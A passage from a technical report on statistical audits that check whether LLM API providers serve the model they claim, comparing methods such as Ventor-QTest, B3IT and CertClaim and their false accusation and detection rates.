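Mei and colleagues checked the false accusation rate on 26 endpoints that they considered honest, 17 for Qwen3.8-27B and 9 for Gemma-4-31B-it. They simulated 4,000 audits of each by drawing 200 responses at a time from a larger collection. The highest rate was 0.069, for longer answers from one Gemma endpoint, and only three endpoints exceeded 0.01 under either type of request.

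The preset limit was 0.10, so all 26 passed. But the endpoint at 0.069 exceeded the 0.05 that the calibration guarantees for configurations in the pool. It may have used a setting outside the pool, or its responses may have differed from the calibration data in some other way.

Leaving out one kind of setting had a much larger effect. When Mei and colleagues removed the five penalty configurations from the pool, the test flagged the Qwen developer's own endpoint in 26.9% of short-answer audits, compared with at most 3.5% when the pool included them. The missing setting was publicly documented, since the model card recommends a presence penalty of 1.5 with reasoning off, which is how the short-answer requests ran.

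A verifier can easily overlook such a default. The audit reached these endpoints through the marketplace OpenRouter. According to OpenRouter's documentation, the provider applies its own default for any sampling parameter that a request omits, so specifying temperature and top-p does not switch off a penalty. Mei and colleagues knew to include penalties because they had profiled the developer's endpoint in an earlier study. A verifier without that knowledge could have accused the model's own developer of substitution.

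System prompts caused even more false accusations. One Qwen endpoint adds its own system prompt, according to its documentation. The test flagged this endpoint in 79% of short-answer audits and 99% of audits with longer answers. The pool already contained a default system prompt, but that evidently did not cover the endpoint's own prompt.

Mei and colleagues had excluded this endpoint before calculating the headline rate, along with nine others that used 4-bit weights, added a system prompt or ignored the requested temperature. Six of these ten exceeded the 10% limit under at least one type of request. Whether all six count as false accusations depends on what the operators promised, especially about precision. The endpoint with the documented prompt is a clearer case of false accusation, since disclosed additions to a model may be part of the service a customer buys, as Wu, Zhao and colleagues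 (2026) point out in *What the Middleman Delivers*.

### Settings outside the pool

The 5% limit is not guaranteed for operators whose settings are outside the pool. The only evidence for them is that 26 endpoints stayed below 10%. If those endpoints had been a random sample of honest services, up to about 11% of such services could still exceed 10%, with 95% confidence. The sample was not random, because the endpoints served only two models through one marketplace and had passed a screening for unusual settings.

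No one confirmed that the 26 endpoints were honest, either. Mei and colleagues relied on the providers' descriptions and a short check that the services responded to changes in temperature. If a provider had secretly substituted a model and passed the test, Mei and colleagues would have counted it as an honest operator correctly cleared.

Some unlisted settings are probably safe. The fit can handle a temperature between two listed values, and a penalty of 1.4 probably has about the same effect as one of 1.5. There is no similar reason to expect an unlisted system prompt to be safe, which matters because agents usually have long system prompts that describe their tools and duties.

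Adding the documented prompt to the pool would require a higher threshold for short Qwen answers, and the test already missed 10% substitution by the older Qwen model in most audits. If the operator discloses the exact text, the verifier can instead include it in the input when scoring that operator's responses. The scores then account for the behavior the prompt causes, and the threshold for other operators can stay the same.

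## Auditing when the only reference is another endpoint

API-TAIL and seeded replay both need a copy of the claimed model's weights, which nobody outside the developer has if the model is closed. Even when the weights are published, the model can be too expensive to run. *Ventor-QTest* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Kimi K2, a large open model whose deployment guide requires 16 high-end GPUs for the smallest listed setup.

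When the only reference is another endpoint, usually the developer's own service, the verifier has to sample honest behavior from it. That service has its own prompt format, defaults, safeguards and faults, so another operator's outputs can differ from its outputs even when both run exactly the same model.

### Kimi K2 and its vendors

After Moonshot AI released its model Kimi K2, users reported that the model's tool calls were unreliable on some other companies' services. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* sent 4,000 requests to each service and compared the responses with those from Moonshot AI's own service.

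The trigger score measures whether an operator's service calls a tool on the same requests as Moonshot's. The score is 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of the operator's tool-calling responses for which Moonshot's service also called a tool, and R is the share of Moonshot's tool-calling responses for which the operator's service also called one. Schema accuracy is the share of tool calls whose arguments have the required format.

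Because the model's choices are partly random, repeated runs on Moonshot's own service don't fully agree. For K2 version 0905, these runs scored 84% on average and 82.71% at worst, and Moonshot accepted any operator above 80%. With about 1,300 tool calls, chance moves the score by roughly one point, so the cutoff leaves some room for harmless differences. Moonshot chose the cutoff by judgment and did not estimate a false accusation rate.

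The November 2025 results for K2 0905 cover twelve other companies and two open-source serving programs, vLLM and SGLang. The table shows some of them.

| Service | Trigger score | Tool calls | Schema accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | reference | 1,274 | 100% |
| Fireworks | above 80% | 1,453 | 100% |
| vLLM | above 80% | 1,325 | 76% |
| SGLang | above 80% | 1,269 | 73% |
| Together | above 80% | 1,266 | 72% |
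| Groq | 70% | 1,042 | 100% |
| Nebius | 51% | 644 | 84% |

Together and three other companies had a schema accuracy of 72% to 73%. This is well below Moonshot's 100% but close to what the published model achieved in the two open-source programs.

vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes how a developer found out why. The first run with the published weights produced only 248 tool calls, 218 of them valid, while Moonshot's service made 1,286. Even if all 248 had matched calls by Moonshot's service, the trigger score could not have exceeded 32%, which is lower than any company's score in the November table. The developer traced the failures to three faults in how vLLM and the model's prompt template worked together:

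- vLLM dropped a setting that the template had not declared, so the prompt lacked the marker that opens the assistant's turn. The model often continued the conversation as plain text instead of calling a tool.
- vLLM converted empty messages into lists, and the template copied the lists' code into the prompt.
- vLLM's parser discarded tool calls whose identifiers lacked an expected prefix.

After Moonshot corrected the template, the trigger score rose to 83.57%, almost the same as the score from comparing Moonshot's service with itself. About a quarter of the tool calls still failed the format check, some because the model called tools that the request had not offered. Moonshot's service prevents this with a component called the Enforcer, which restricts the tokens the model can generate. The reference policy therefore depended on both the weights and the Enforcer, so an operator who served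 only the weights could not match it.

Decoding settings were another cause. In *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, Moonshot attributes a significant portion of the odd benchmark scores reported for its K2 Thinking model to misused decoding parameters. It then fixed the temperature at 1.0 and top-p at 0.95 for thinking mode on its own service. Some operators in the table may still have been dishonest. *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (Lin, Wan and colleagues, 2026) did find cases of substitution, but a low score in Moonshot's comparison is weak evidence of it.

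### When the developer's own service is faulty

The reference endpoint can also depart from its specification. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three faults that degraded its Claude models in August and September 2025, none of which involved substituting a model.

The first was a routing error that sent some short requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for very long inputs. It initially affected about 0.8% of requests, but the share reached 16% in the worst hour after a routine change in load balancing. A second fault, on servers with Google's TPU chips, occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, such as Thai characters in an English answer. The third was a compiler bug in the code that picks the most likely tokens. For certain batch sizes, it sometimes dropped the most likely token.

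Anthropic's evaluations missed the problem, partly because the models often recovered from isolated mistakes. The faults also affected some platforms more than others. On Amazon Bedrock, which resells Claude, at most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted. A verifier who used Anthropic's API as the reference during the worst hour could have found a real difference and blamed Amazon for it, even though Amazon's service was closer to the specification.

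### Ventor-QTest: a test of one time window

Wu and colleagues treat a service as a series of policies, one for each time window, because an operator may switch hardware, precision or routing between windows. Their main test requires probabilities from the reference endpoint but only text from the audited one. In August 2026 they applied the test to seven services offering DeepSeek V4 Flash, including the developer's own, which was also the reference.

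1. The verifier writes 12 prompts, each asking the model to pick one of two to four digits, with equal or unequal weights.
2. The reference endpoint returns the probability of each digit, once per prompt.
3. The verifier sends each prompt to the audited service 50 times at temperature 1, which makes 600 requests, and counts the digits. Any other response goes into a separate category.
4. For each prompt, the verifier estimates the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the service from the reference. It subtracts the average estimate that honest samples would give and averages the results over the 12 prompts.
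5. The verifier obtains a p-value by simulating 20,000 honest audits from the reference probabilities.

The subtraction is necessary because an honest sample never matches the reference exactly. With 50 actions from the three-tool agent, the simplest estimate of the divergence averages about 0.02 nats even when the agent is honest. Because they test seven services, Wu and colleagues also apply the Holm correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value by seven, the next smallest by six and so on. This limits the chance of any false accusation to 5%.

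Testing one service costs about a third of a cent at the developer's prices. Fifty repeats per prompt give 90% power to detect an average divergence of 0.031 nats, according to Wu and colleagues' approximation.

The developer's service scored −0.0007 and passed. The other six scored between 0.12 and 0.57, and the test rejected all of them with a corrected p-value of 0.00035. But the test uses a simple null, which specifies one exact distribution, so an honest service with different sampling settings would fail too. Wu and colleagues did not preserve each service's top-p setting. A top-p cutoff of 0.9 can raise the score by at most −log 0.9, or 0.105 nats. That could explain the two lowest scores, given their margins of error, but not the others. A service that ignored the requested temperature and always returned the most likely digit would score 0.69 on an even choice between two digits,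 higher than any of the six. The scores alone therefore don't indicate that any of the six services used a different model.

A failed test does not indicate worse service. The copy on Volcengine Ark failed the test but completed 59.6% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark for agents that use a command line. The developer's own service completed 53.9%.

### Why 600 requests may be worth only 79

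The test assumes that the 600 requests are independent draws from fixed distributions. Even if that holds within a window, the result applies only to that window. A verifier who wants to judge a service's usual behavior has to allow for variation between windows.

Suppose that on an honest service the share of calls to tool C averages 0.090, as in the reference, but varies between windows with a standard deviation τ of 0.03. If the verifier makes n requests in each of B windows, the variance of the observed share is

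τ²/B + ( p(1 − p) − τ² ) / (Bn), with p = 0.090.

More requests per window shrink only the second term. With all 600 requests in one window, the standard deviation is 0.032. A verifier who treated the requests as independent draws from the long-run policy would calculate 0.012, and would wrongly flag this honest service about 28% of the time using a one-sided test at the 5% level. The 600 requests estimate the long-run share only as precisely as 79 requests would if each were made in a separate window. Even a million requests in one window would be no more precise than 91 made in separate windows.

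Spreading the 600 requests over 20 windows reduces the standard deviation to 0.013. The verifier can then treat each window's average as one observation, as Helm and Priebe treated each wording as one unit. Using more windows also helps catch occasional deviations. If an operator uses a substitute in 5% of windows, an audit of one randomly chosen window has a 95% chance of missing it, however many requests the audit includes. An audit needs 59 windows to have a 95% chance of including at least one with the substitute. Honest faults can also be intermittent. Fireworks AI's *The Benchmark Gap* describes one in its Kimi K2.5 service that appeared only under load, when some responses ended before the model had called the required tool.

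Requests within a window may not be independent either. Anthropic's routing was "sticky", so once a faulty server had handled a request, it was likely to handle the follow-ups. In the worst hour, 600 requests from unrelated sessions would have included about 96 misrouted ones. If all 600 had belonged to one session, the verifier would most likely have found that almost none or almost all of them were misrouted.

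Wu and colleagues measured little of this variation because they sampled most services in only one window. They collected four more batches from DigitalOcean, and these scored between 0.121 and 0.148. That spread is smaller than the sampling error of a single score, so it shows no sign of change, but four batches can't rule out rare deviations.

A second probe checked for such deviations in 20 longer outputs from each service by measuring how far the average surprisal of 500 tokens was from the average expected under the reference model. One service, StreamLake, had the smallest median deviation but the second-largest 95th percentile, which could mean that it was usually faithful and occasionally far off. But with 20 outputs, the 95th percentile is essentially the second-largest value, and Wu and colleagues set no threshold for accusing a service based on these deviations.

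The reference endpoint also varies over time, but the test treats its probabilities as exact. A verifier can reduce this problem by alternating requests between the two endpoints in every window. The verifier can also compare the reference with itself across windows, as Moonshot did across repeated runs, to see how much variation to expect from an honest service.

### AgentProv: a change of model or a change of prompt

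The tool-choice test of Wang and colleagues needs only samples from both endpoints, so it also works for closed models. The statistic is the sum of the squared differences in tool shares over the 20 tasks. In the three-tool example, the agent's deviation contributes 2 × 0.155², or 0.048. With 50 actions from each endpoint, chance adds about 0.020.

A permutation test sets the threshold by shuffling the endpoint labels only among responses to the same task, because different tasks offer different tools and a choice between calendars can't be compared with a choice between email services. Shuffling within each task also keeps 50 responses per endpoint on every task. Otherwise, some shuffled data sets would contain more calendar responses from one endpoint than from the other, and this imbalance would look like a difference in policy.

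The permutation test guarantees the 5% level only if honest policies are identical, so the guarantee doesn't cover an added system prompt. The table breaks down the system-prompt experiment from the start of the report and adds a change of model, the rank-based uniformity test and two more prompts. It shows how often each test rejected the claimed model. Every rejection in the prompt rows is a false accusation, because those rows still use the claimed model.

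| What changed | Tool choices | Model Equality Testing | Rank test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 630 of 630 | 630 of 630 | 630 of 630 |
| Prompt: one blank space | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Prompt: "You are a helpful assistant." | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Prompt: customer service, 50 tokens | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Prompt: safety policy | 0 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Prompt: agent framework | 2 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

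All three tests can tell models apart, but only the tool-choice test is usually unaffected by a change of prompt. A prompt can change every sentence a model writes without changing which calendar it chooses. The false accusation with the customer-service prompt involved Gemma-3-1B, which began to format its tool calls differently.

The last row is the most relevant to agents because real agents run inside such frameworks. In that row, the test wrongly flagged two of six honest models. The experiment covered only a few small models. Even if the 15 cases in the first three prompt rows were independent, the true error rate could be as high as 32% given the one error observed. Lu and colleagues later found that the test also produced false positives on coding agents.

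For closed models, Wang and colleagues used OpenAI's official API as the reference. The test accepted all nine OpenAI models when it compared each with itself, and rejected all 36 pairs of different models. It also accepted all nine when OpenRouter resold them. This is consistent with OpenRouter forwarding the requests to OpenAI, though outsiders cannot confirm that it does.

The test is much weaker against partial substitution. When GPT-4o answered half of the requests and the cheaper GPT-4o-mini answered the other half, the test accepted the mixture as GPT-4o. It also accepted a mixture as GPT-5.4 when GPT-5.4-mini answered 60% of the requests. This is partly because the statistic squares the differences, so an even mixture leaves only a quarter of the signal, as in the Llama audit.

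### B3IT: comparing an endpoint with its own past

A verifier can avoid the search for a matching reference by testing whether the endpoint has changed between two samples. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) proposes such a test, called B3IT. Suppose an honest operator's hidden prompt raises tool C's logit from 0 to 1. This would invalidate a comparison with another endpoint, but it cancels out when the old and new samples come from the same endpoint, because the prompt affects both. The same is true of an unknown penalty, precision or serving program, as long as it stays constant.

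B3IT uses prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely first token of the answer. If their logits differ by d, the odds between them at temperature T are exp(d/T). If the two are tied and a slight change to the weights raises one logit by 0.01, the odds go from 1 to 1.01 at temperature 1, but to about 22,000 at temperature 0.001. Without a tie, the same change would almost never alter the answer at such a low temperature.

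Chauvin and colleagues find these prompts by sending many very short inputs three times each at temperature 0 and keeping those that produce different answers. Rounding and varying server load make ties common enough in practice, although exact ties should be very rare. The search found at least one such prompt for 78% of 131 commercial endpoints. The verifier records 50 answers to each selected prompt and later sends the same prompts again.

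The simplest version of the test reports a change if a token appears in one sample but not in the other. If k tokens are equally likely and the old sample is large, the chance of a false alarm from n new answers is at most about

k(1 − 1/k)ⁿ.

For two tokens, this is 25% with three new answers and 0.2% with ten. Chauvin and colleagues collected only three answers per prompt each day, so they used a stricter rule for live monitoring. They averaged the total variation distance over up to five prompts and reported a change only if the average stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then stayed above 0.5 for at least another four.

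Monitoring 53 endpoints for 23 days turned up eight such changes. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of them, in which requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 were redirected to a different model, Ministral-3-14B. Two others may reflect a similar replacement of an older DeepSeek model. The causes of the remaining five are unknown. Hourly monitoring would cost about $0.52 per endpoint per year.

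The null hypothesis is that the model has not changed, not that it is the model the operator claims to serve. An operator who served a substitute from the first day would pass indefinitely, because both samples would come from the substitute. But an honest operator could fail after updating a system prompt or moving to new hardware. Even an unchanged prompt template can cause a failure if it inserts the current date, as the standard Llama 3.2 template does.

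A verifier could connect change detection to the original claim by auditing the endpoint thoroughly once, with the operator's settings disclosed, and collecting the B3IT samples at the same time. A later alarm would then justify repeating the audit, but not accusing the operator. The monitoring rule would probably still miss an operator who later diverted a small share of requests. Diverting 16% of requests, the share that Anthropic misrouted in its worst hour, changes the policy by at most 0.16 in total variation, while the rule triggers only on a lasting rise above 0.5.

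## CertClaim: auditing coding agents with unknown system prompts and reasoning modes

An operator that won't disclose its exact settings may still agree to choose them from a list. The verifier can then run the claimed model with each set of settings on the list and check whether any accounts for the agent's behavior. CertClaim (Lu et al., November 2026) does this for coding agents, which read, edit and run code for a developer.

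The verifier runs the harness, the program that gives the model tasks and carries out its commands, so the verifier chooses the tasks and sees every action. The operator controls the weights and the deployment settings, including any background material it adds to each request.

### A claim that includes a list of deployments

In CertClaim, a claim consists of a model and a finite list of deployments, each of which fixes everything the operator controls. An operator is honest if it serves the claimed model in one listed deployment throughout the audit. The verifier doesn't know which one, so the null hypothesis is composite.

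The list for the open model Qwen3.5-27B has nine deployments: the default, a preset with reasoning on, two presets with reasoning off, two with an added system prompt (one generic, one assigning a role), two 8-bit versions, and one with project notes inserted. The list for the closed-weight model GPT-5.4 has six: the default, low and medium reasoning effort, two with the same kinds of system prompt, and one with project notes.

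### Calibrating each deployment

The verifier first runs the claimed model in each listed deployment. A batch has three coding tasks, one of each type, and the agent does each task twice with one thing changed:

- The prompt tells the agent to run the tests before finishing, or doesn't.
- The agent's first attempt to run the tests fails with a temporary error, or works normally.
- One of the visible tests contradicts the specification, or none does.

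The study used 4 to 16 calibration batches per deployment and usually one batch per audit. The verifier scores each task on several measures, such as how the agent moves between inspecting, editing and testing, and how many calls it makes to the model. For open models, it also computes how likely the agent's tokens are under the claimed weights.

For each deployment, a permutation test compares the audit's scores with the calibration scores. Like the tool-choice test, it shuffles the audit and calibration labels only among tasks of the same type. Each of the three types has one audit task and four calibration tasks, so there are 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 ways to assign the labels, and the smallest possible p-value is 1/125, or 0.008. The test uses the same shuffles to combine all the measures into one p-value for the coding tasks.

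The verifier also sends short probes outside the coding sessions. For open models, one probe resembles the rank-based uniformity test, but the verifier generates reference responses in every listed deployment instead of one. The verifier takes other probes from published audits and recalibrates them in the same way. Each probe gives one p-value per deployment.

### Combining the evidence within a deployment

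Suppose an operator serves a 4-bit copy of the claimed model, and the list has only two deployments. The table shows invented p-values for two kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | Reasoning on | Reasoning off | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks | 0.60 | 0.004 | 0.60 |
| Token ranks | 0.006 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Twice the smaller p-value | 0.012 | 0.008 | 0.012 |

The claimed model would account for the coding task results only with reasoning on and for the token ranks only with reasoning off, so no single deployment explains both.

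In each column, CertClaim doubles the smaller p-value, because two kinds of evidence give two chances of a false alarm. It then takes the highest result across deployments, 0.012, and rejects the claim because this is below 0.05.

The reverse order first takes the highest p-value in each row to check whether any one kind of evidence rules out both deployments. These values are 0.60 and 0.40, far above the 0.025 cutoff for two kinds of evidence, so the reverse order accepts the claim even though the service matches neither deployment.

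CertClaim's order catches every substitute that the reverse order would. If one kind of evidence rules out every deployment, each deployment has at least one kind of evidence against it, so CertClaim also rejects.

A real 4-bit copy of Qwen3.5-27B gave a similar result. At a requested temperature of 0.5, one of the deployments with reasoning off explained the copy's token ranks almost perfectly, with 13.3% of them in the top tenth, where 10% should be. At temperature 1, 58.9% were in the top tenth. This deployment therefore failed CertClaim's requirement that a single deployment explain the ranks at both temperatures.

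When the 4-bit copy ran with listed settings, CertClaim detected it in every audit, compared with 66.7% of audits with the reverse order. Across all substitutes running with listed settings, average detection rose less, from 93.2% to 96.0%. The false accusation rate was slightly higher in a few cases, such as 7.1% instead of 2.4% for the model Qwen3-Coder.

### The guarantee and its assumptions

Lu and colleagues prove that CertClaim accuses an honest operator with probability at most α in every listed deployment, whatever the size of the audit. With k kinds of evidence, the rule accuses only if every deployment has a p-value of at most α/k for some kind of evidence. This includes the deployment that the honest operator really uses. There, each kind of evidence gives a p-value that low with probability at most α/k, so

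P(accusation) ≤ k × α/k = α.

The kinds of evidence may depend on each other in any way. The length of the list doesn't require a correction either, because this audit, like the Llama audit, rejects only if every reference fails.

The proof requires the operator to stay in one listed deployment throughout the audit. The verifier must fix its scoring rules before calibration, and each probe's p-values must be valid on their own. The audit data must also be exchangeable with the calibration data from the operator's deployment, meaning that any differences between the two are due to chance.

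Small differences in procedure can break exchangeability. At first, the researchers generated reference responses for one probe by requesting many samples at once, whereas the audit requested one sample at a time. This made the p-values invalid for a deployment at temperature 0.15 when the probe used 1,600 prompts. Drawing the reference responses one at a time solved the problem.

The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration runs. Suppose a verifier accuses whenever one audit score exceeds all 19 calibration scores. The verifier then accuses an honest operator 5% of the time on average, but some sets of 19 scores are unusually low, and in about one set in seven the false accusation rate is above 10%. If a verifier calibrates once and reuses an unusually low set for many audits, the higher rate applies to all of them.

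### One reference deployment or nine

To measure the effect of the list, Lu and colleagues also tested the same kinds of evidence against the default deployment alone. For Qwen3.5-27B, this led to false accusations in 68.6% of 360 honest audits, compared with 1.4% when the null hypothesis included all nine deployments.

For the other seven claims, the single-deployment null led to false accusations in 5.6% to 86.8% of honest audits, depending on the model, compared with 0% to 7.1% for the full lists. The lowest rates under the single-deployment null were 5.6% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 6.2% for Claude Opus 5.5, so the listed changes hardly affected the test for these two models.

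The single-deployment error rate also rose with the size of the audit, as expected from the proof about slightly wrong references. It rose from 23.7% to 37.0% on the coding tasks alone, averaged over the open models, as mentioned earlier. With the full lists, the error rate in these experiments stayed at or below 3.9%.

### Why a wider tolerance fails

If a verifier instead kept the single reference and allowed enough distance from it to accept honest deployments, it could also accept altered models. Lu and colleagues measured how far the coding-task evidence of different services lay from the default deployment of Qwen3.5-27B, in units of its expected sampling variation. The median distance was between 4.6 and 13.5 for three honest deployments, but only 1.7 to 3.1 for three altered models: a 4-bit copy, a version edited to preserve the model's behavior, and a version whose tendency to refuse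 requests had been removed.

Any tolerance wide enough for all the honest deployments therefore also accepts the altered models. Lu and colleagues used the honest audits to choose the smallest tolerance that was wide enough, which favored this method. It still detected none of the three altered models, and across all ten substitutes it detected the substitution in only 26.3% of audits. When the list replaced the tolerance, the detection rate with the same coding-task evidence was about 67%.

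The researchers think this is because sampling settings and prompts shape a whole session, whereas small edits to the weights change it only slightly. The list accounts for differences in settings and prompts, but it doesn't make the weight edits easier to detect. Even when the comparison was with the nearest listed deployment, the coding tasks barely distinguished the three altered models from the claimed one, so CertClaim needed the separate probes to detect them.

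### Results across 18 settings

The full experiment covered 18 combinations of eight claimed models, two harnesses and three task collections, using 44 models and about 37,000 agent runs. CertClaim perfectly separated substitutes from honest services on the collection of 506 real software issues.

Lu and colleagues compared CertClaim with six earlier methods. Four have appeared in earlier sections: Model Equality Testing, the rank-based uniformity test, the tool-choice test, and the audit in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (IRIS), which prompts a model for random numbers and strings. The other two are LLMmap, which classifies answers to eight crafted questions, and KBF, which looks for wrong answers that a model repeats near the limits of its knowledge.

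The table's middle columns are for Qwen3.5-27B on one harness. "Passed" means the false accusation rate met the study's criterion for a 5% level. The last column gives the average AUC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Method | Honest audits accused | Substitutes detected | Settings passed | Average AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | 22.2% | 40.0% | 1 of 18 | 0.73 |
| LLMmap | 48.1% | 30.0% | 11 of 18 | 0.73 |
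| Rank test | 70.4% | 97.5% | 0 of 13 | 0.59 |
| KBF | 18.6% | 52.5% | 12 of 18 | 0.76 |
| IRIS | 22.2% | 24.3% | 7 of 18 | 0.69 |
| Tool choices | 50.9% | 96.2% | 0 of 18 | 0.75 |
| CertClaim | 1.4% | 100% | 18 of 18 | 0.99 |

The rank test and the tool-choice test flagged nearly every substitute, but they also flagged at least half of the honest services. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the earlier methods, because each used a single reference while the honest services used the whole list. IRIS, for example, is not designed to detect changes in reasoning effort, but it flagged every honest audit with reasoning off because it compares a service with one trusted reference.

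Lu and colleagues therefore recalibrated five of the earlier methods over the full lists. This removed most false positives, but each method still missed at least one substitute. Model Equality Testing did worse than chance against the Qwen model with refusals removed. The tool-choice test separated every Qwen substitute almost perfectly but still wrongly flagged 86.1% of honest GPT-5.4 audits.

That last figure is surprising because Wang and colleagues found no false accusations when they compared 36 models with themselves. The likely cause is variation between sessions. The tool-choice test treats its 1,000 requests as independent, so a small shift between sessions can look like strong evidence, as can happen when many requests are made in one time window. For coding tasks, CertClaim avoids this problem by treating each task, not each action, as one observation.

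Another test for coding agents has a similar weakness. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (2026) identifies which of several known models a coding agent is running, using reference runs collected under controlled settings. No code was available, so Lu and colleagues wrote their own version, with each known model in its default deployment. Their version wrongly flagged 51.1% of honest Qwen3.5-27B audits because it misclassified honest deployments as altered copies of the model.

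Most of CertClaim's power came from the probes. The probes alone reached an average AUC of 0.988, compared with 0.935 for the coding tasks alone and 0.992 for both together. The coding tasks helped more when an operator substituted only part of the traffic, raising average detection from 86.1% to 90.5%. The hardest case was an operator that sent 30% of GPT-5.6 Sol's calls to GPT-5.4 Mini. CertClaim caught it in half of the audits, and four batches of tasks did no better than one. An operator that adapts to the audit can lower these detection rates further.

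### Merged models

CertClaim was weakest against merged models, whose weights are an average of the claimed model's and a related model's:

merged weights = (1 − λ) × claimed weights + λ × related weights.

Its average AUC against them was 0.877, still better than the best earlier method's 0.728. Nearly all the misses involved Devstral-Small, an open coding model, merged with its predecessor at λ = 0.1 or 0.25.

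Raising the number of prompts in the token-rank probe from 400 to 1,600 increased the probe's detection rate for a 6-bit copy of Devstral-Small from 8.3% to 91.7%, but its detection rate for the two merges never exceeded 8.3%.

Some deviations are too small for any test to find in a reasonable audit. Lu and colleagues prove that a test with false accusation rate α needs at least

2(1 − α − β)² / d

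independent observations to detect a substitute with probability 1 − β, where d is the Kullback–Leibler divergence per observation from the nearest listed deployment. At a 5% level and 80% power, this is 1.125/d. If a merged model differed by 0.001 nats per task, the audit would need at least 1,125 tasks, or 375 batches.

Failing to detect a merged model may matter less to a customer worried about price. A merged model has as many weights as the claimed model, so the operator saves little or nothing by running it instead. The failure matters more to a customer who relies on tests of the exact model, such as a safety evaluation.

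### Honest operators outside the guarantee

The guarantee does not protect an operator whose deployment is missing from the list. Lu and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest extending the list when it happens. They also ran a few harmless deployments that were not on the lists, including one at temperature 1.3, but excluded them from every reported metric. The study therefore gives no false accusation rate for unlisted settings.

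Such settings may be common. Wang and colleagues scanned 75 endpoints on OpenRouter and found that 44% departed from the model's official chat template, some by adding hidden system prompts. A list with one generic prompt and one role prompt covers few of the prompts that real services use.

For a continuous setting such as temperature, the verifier can list values on a grid, and Lu and colleagues bound the extra risk from values that fall between the listed ones. The bound is of little use for long sessions. Suppose each task takes 10,000 tokens, the choice of each token is as uncertain as the three-tool agent's choice of tool, and honest temperatures run from 0.5 to 1.5. To keep the extra risk below five percentage points, the verifier would have to list about 2,500 temperatures. Fewer might be enough, because the bound is conservative and most tokens in real code are more predictable than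 this example assumes.

An honest operator can also fail the audit by changing deployments partway through. Suppose a score averages 0 with reasoning off and 10 with reasoning on, and varies by about 1 from task to task within each mode. If the operator uses each mode for half of the tasks, the score averages about 5, which matches neither deployment. The verifier rejects the claim, although every task ran on the claimed model in a listed deployment.

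Coding services do change in this way. Between March 4 and April 20, 2026, Anthropic introduced and then reversed the three changes to Claude Code described at the start of the report. Each affected a different slice of traffic on a different schedule, so the combined effect looked like broad, inconsistent degradation. An audit spread over those weeks would have mixed several deployments, including one that nobody would have listed in advance because it resulted from a bug.

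A short audit reduces this risk but may miss occasional substitution. If the bill shows whether a session used reasoning, the verifier could also test sessions with and without reasoning separately, dividing the 5% level between the two tests. It can't separate sessions by system prompt, because it doesn't see the prompt.

### Calibrating through a gateway

For the five closed models, Lu and colleagues collected both the calibration data and the honest audits through a commercial gateway, which resells access to other companies' models. They point out that the gateway's label does not prove which model answered. DeepSeek, for example, temporarily redirected requests for its V4-Flash model to the newer V4.1-Flash.

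If the gateway had substituted a model throughout the study, the calibration data and the honest audits would both have come from the substitute, and CertClaim would have accepted them. The low false accusation rates for closed models therefore show that the gateway behaved consistently, not that it served the named models. A verifier could calibrate on the developer's own service instead, but would then miss changes the developer itself makes.

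Calibration data can also become outdated. In *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?*, Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026) gave Gemini 3 Flash problems of the same kind on four dates. At low reasoning effort, it solved 71% of them on October 24 and 87% on November 11. They conclude that reference data may not represent a model's performance on the day of an audit. But those two audits used only about 37 problems each, so chance could explain the difference.

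CertClaim made false accusations in 25.0% of honest audits of the official 8-bit version of Qwen3-Coder, although that version was on the list. Lu and colleagues suspect that the software on their own servers differed slightly between the calibration and the audits. The figure probably represents only 3 of 12 audits, so it too could be due to chance.

### How the study judged false accusations

CertClaim passed the test for false accusations in all 18 settings, but the criterion was lenient. A method passed if the lower end of a 95% confidence interval for its false accusation rate was at most 5%. For Qwen3-Coder, CertClaim falsely accused the agent in 6 of 84 honest audits, or 7.1%. The interval ran from 2.7% to 14.9%, so it passed.

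Under this rule, small samples make it easier to pass. With 84 honest audits, a method could accuse eight (9.5%) and still pass. With 36, the number for most of the closed models, it could accuse five (13.9%) and still pass, as IRIS did on GPT-5.4.

Under a stricter rule that required an observed false-accusation rate of at most 5%, CertClaim would pass in 16 of the 18 settings. The other two had rates of 7.1% and 6.0%. The experiment itself establishes a rate below 5% only where the upper end of the interval is below 5%, which was true in just four settings, all for Qwen3.5-27B. For GPT-5.4, zero false accusations in 36 audits is still consistent with a rate of up to 9.7%. The audits are also not fully independent, because the researchers repeatedly split the same pool of honest batches into calibration and audit data.

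These figures are consistent with the theorem, but they show that the experiment only weakly tests the theorem's assumptions, especially exchangeability, which a proof can't establish for a real service.

The criterion also pools all the deployments of a model, so a high rate in one can be masked in the total. *API-TAIL* required every honest endpoint to have an observed rate of at most 10%, and this had to hold in at least 16 of 20 repeated calibrations. The 8-bit deployment with a rate of 25.0% would have failed such a rule.

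Lu and colleagues also revised CertClaim after seeing it make false accusations. They traced some errors to the tool-choice test, which an earlier version used as a probe, and added a rule that excludes any probe whose p-values are too often low on honest audits. The rule is sensible, but testing the final version on a new set of honest services would give a fairer estimate of its error rate.

### Who writes the list

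Lu and colleagues built their lists from model cards, programming interfaces and common practice. For real services, they propose that the operator and its users agree on the list, for example in a service agreement. The operator's and users' interests differ because a longer list protects the operator from more false accusations, but it can lower, and never raise, the power that any valid test can achieve against a substitute.

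The list also determines what counts as cheating. Lu and colleagues accept the official 8-bit version of Qwen3.5-27B and treat the official 4-bit version as a substitute. If the agreed list included the 4-bit version, an operator could serve it to every customer and still pass every audit.

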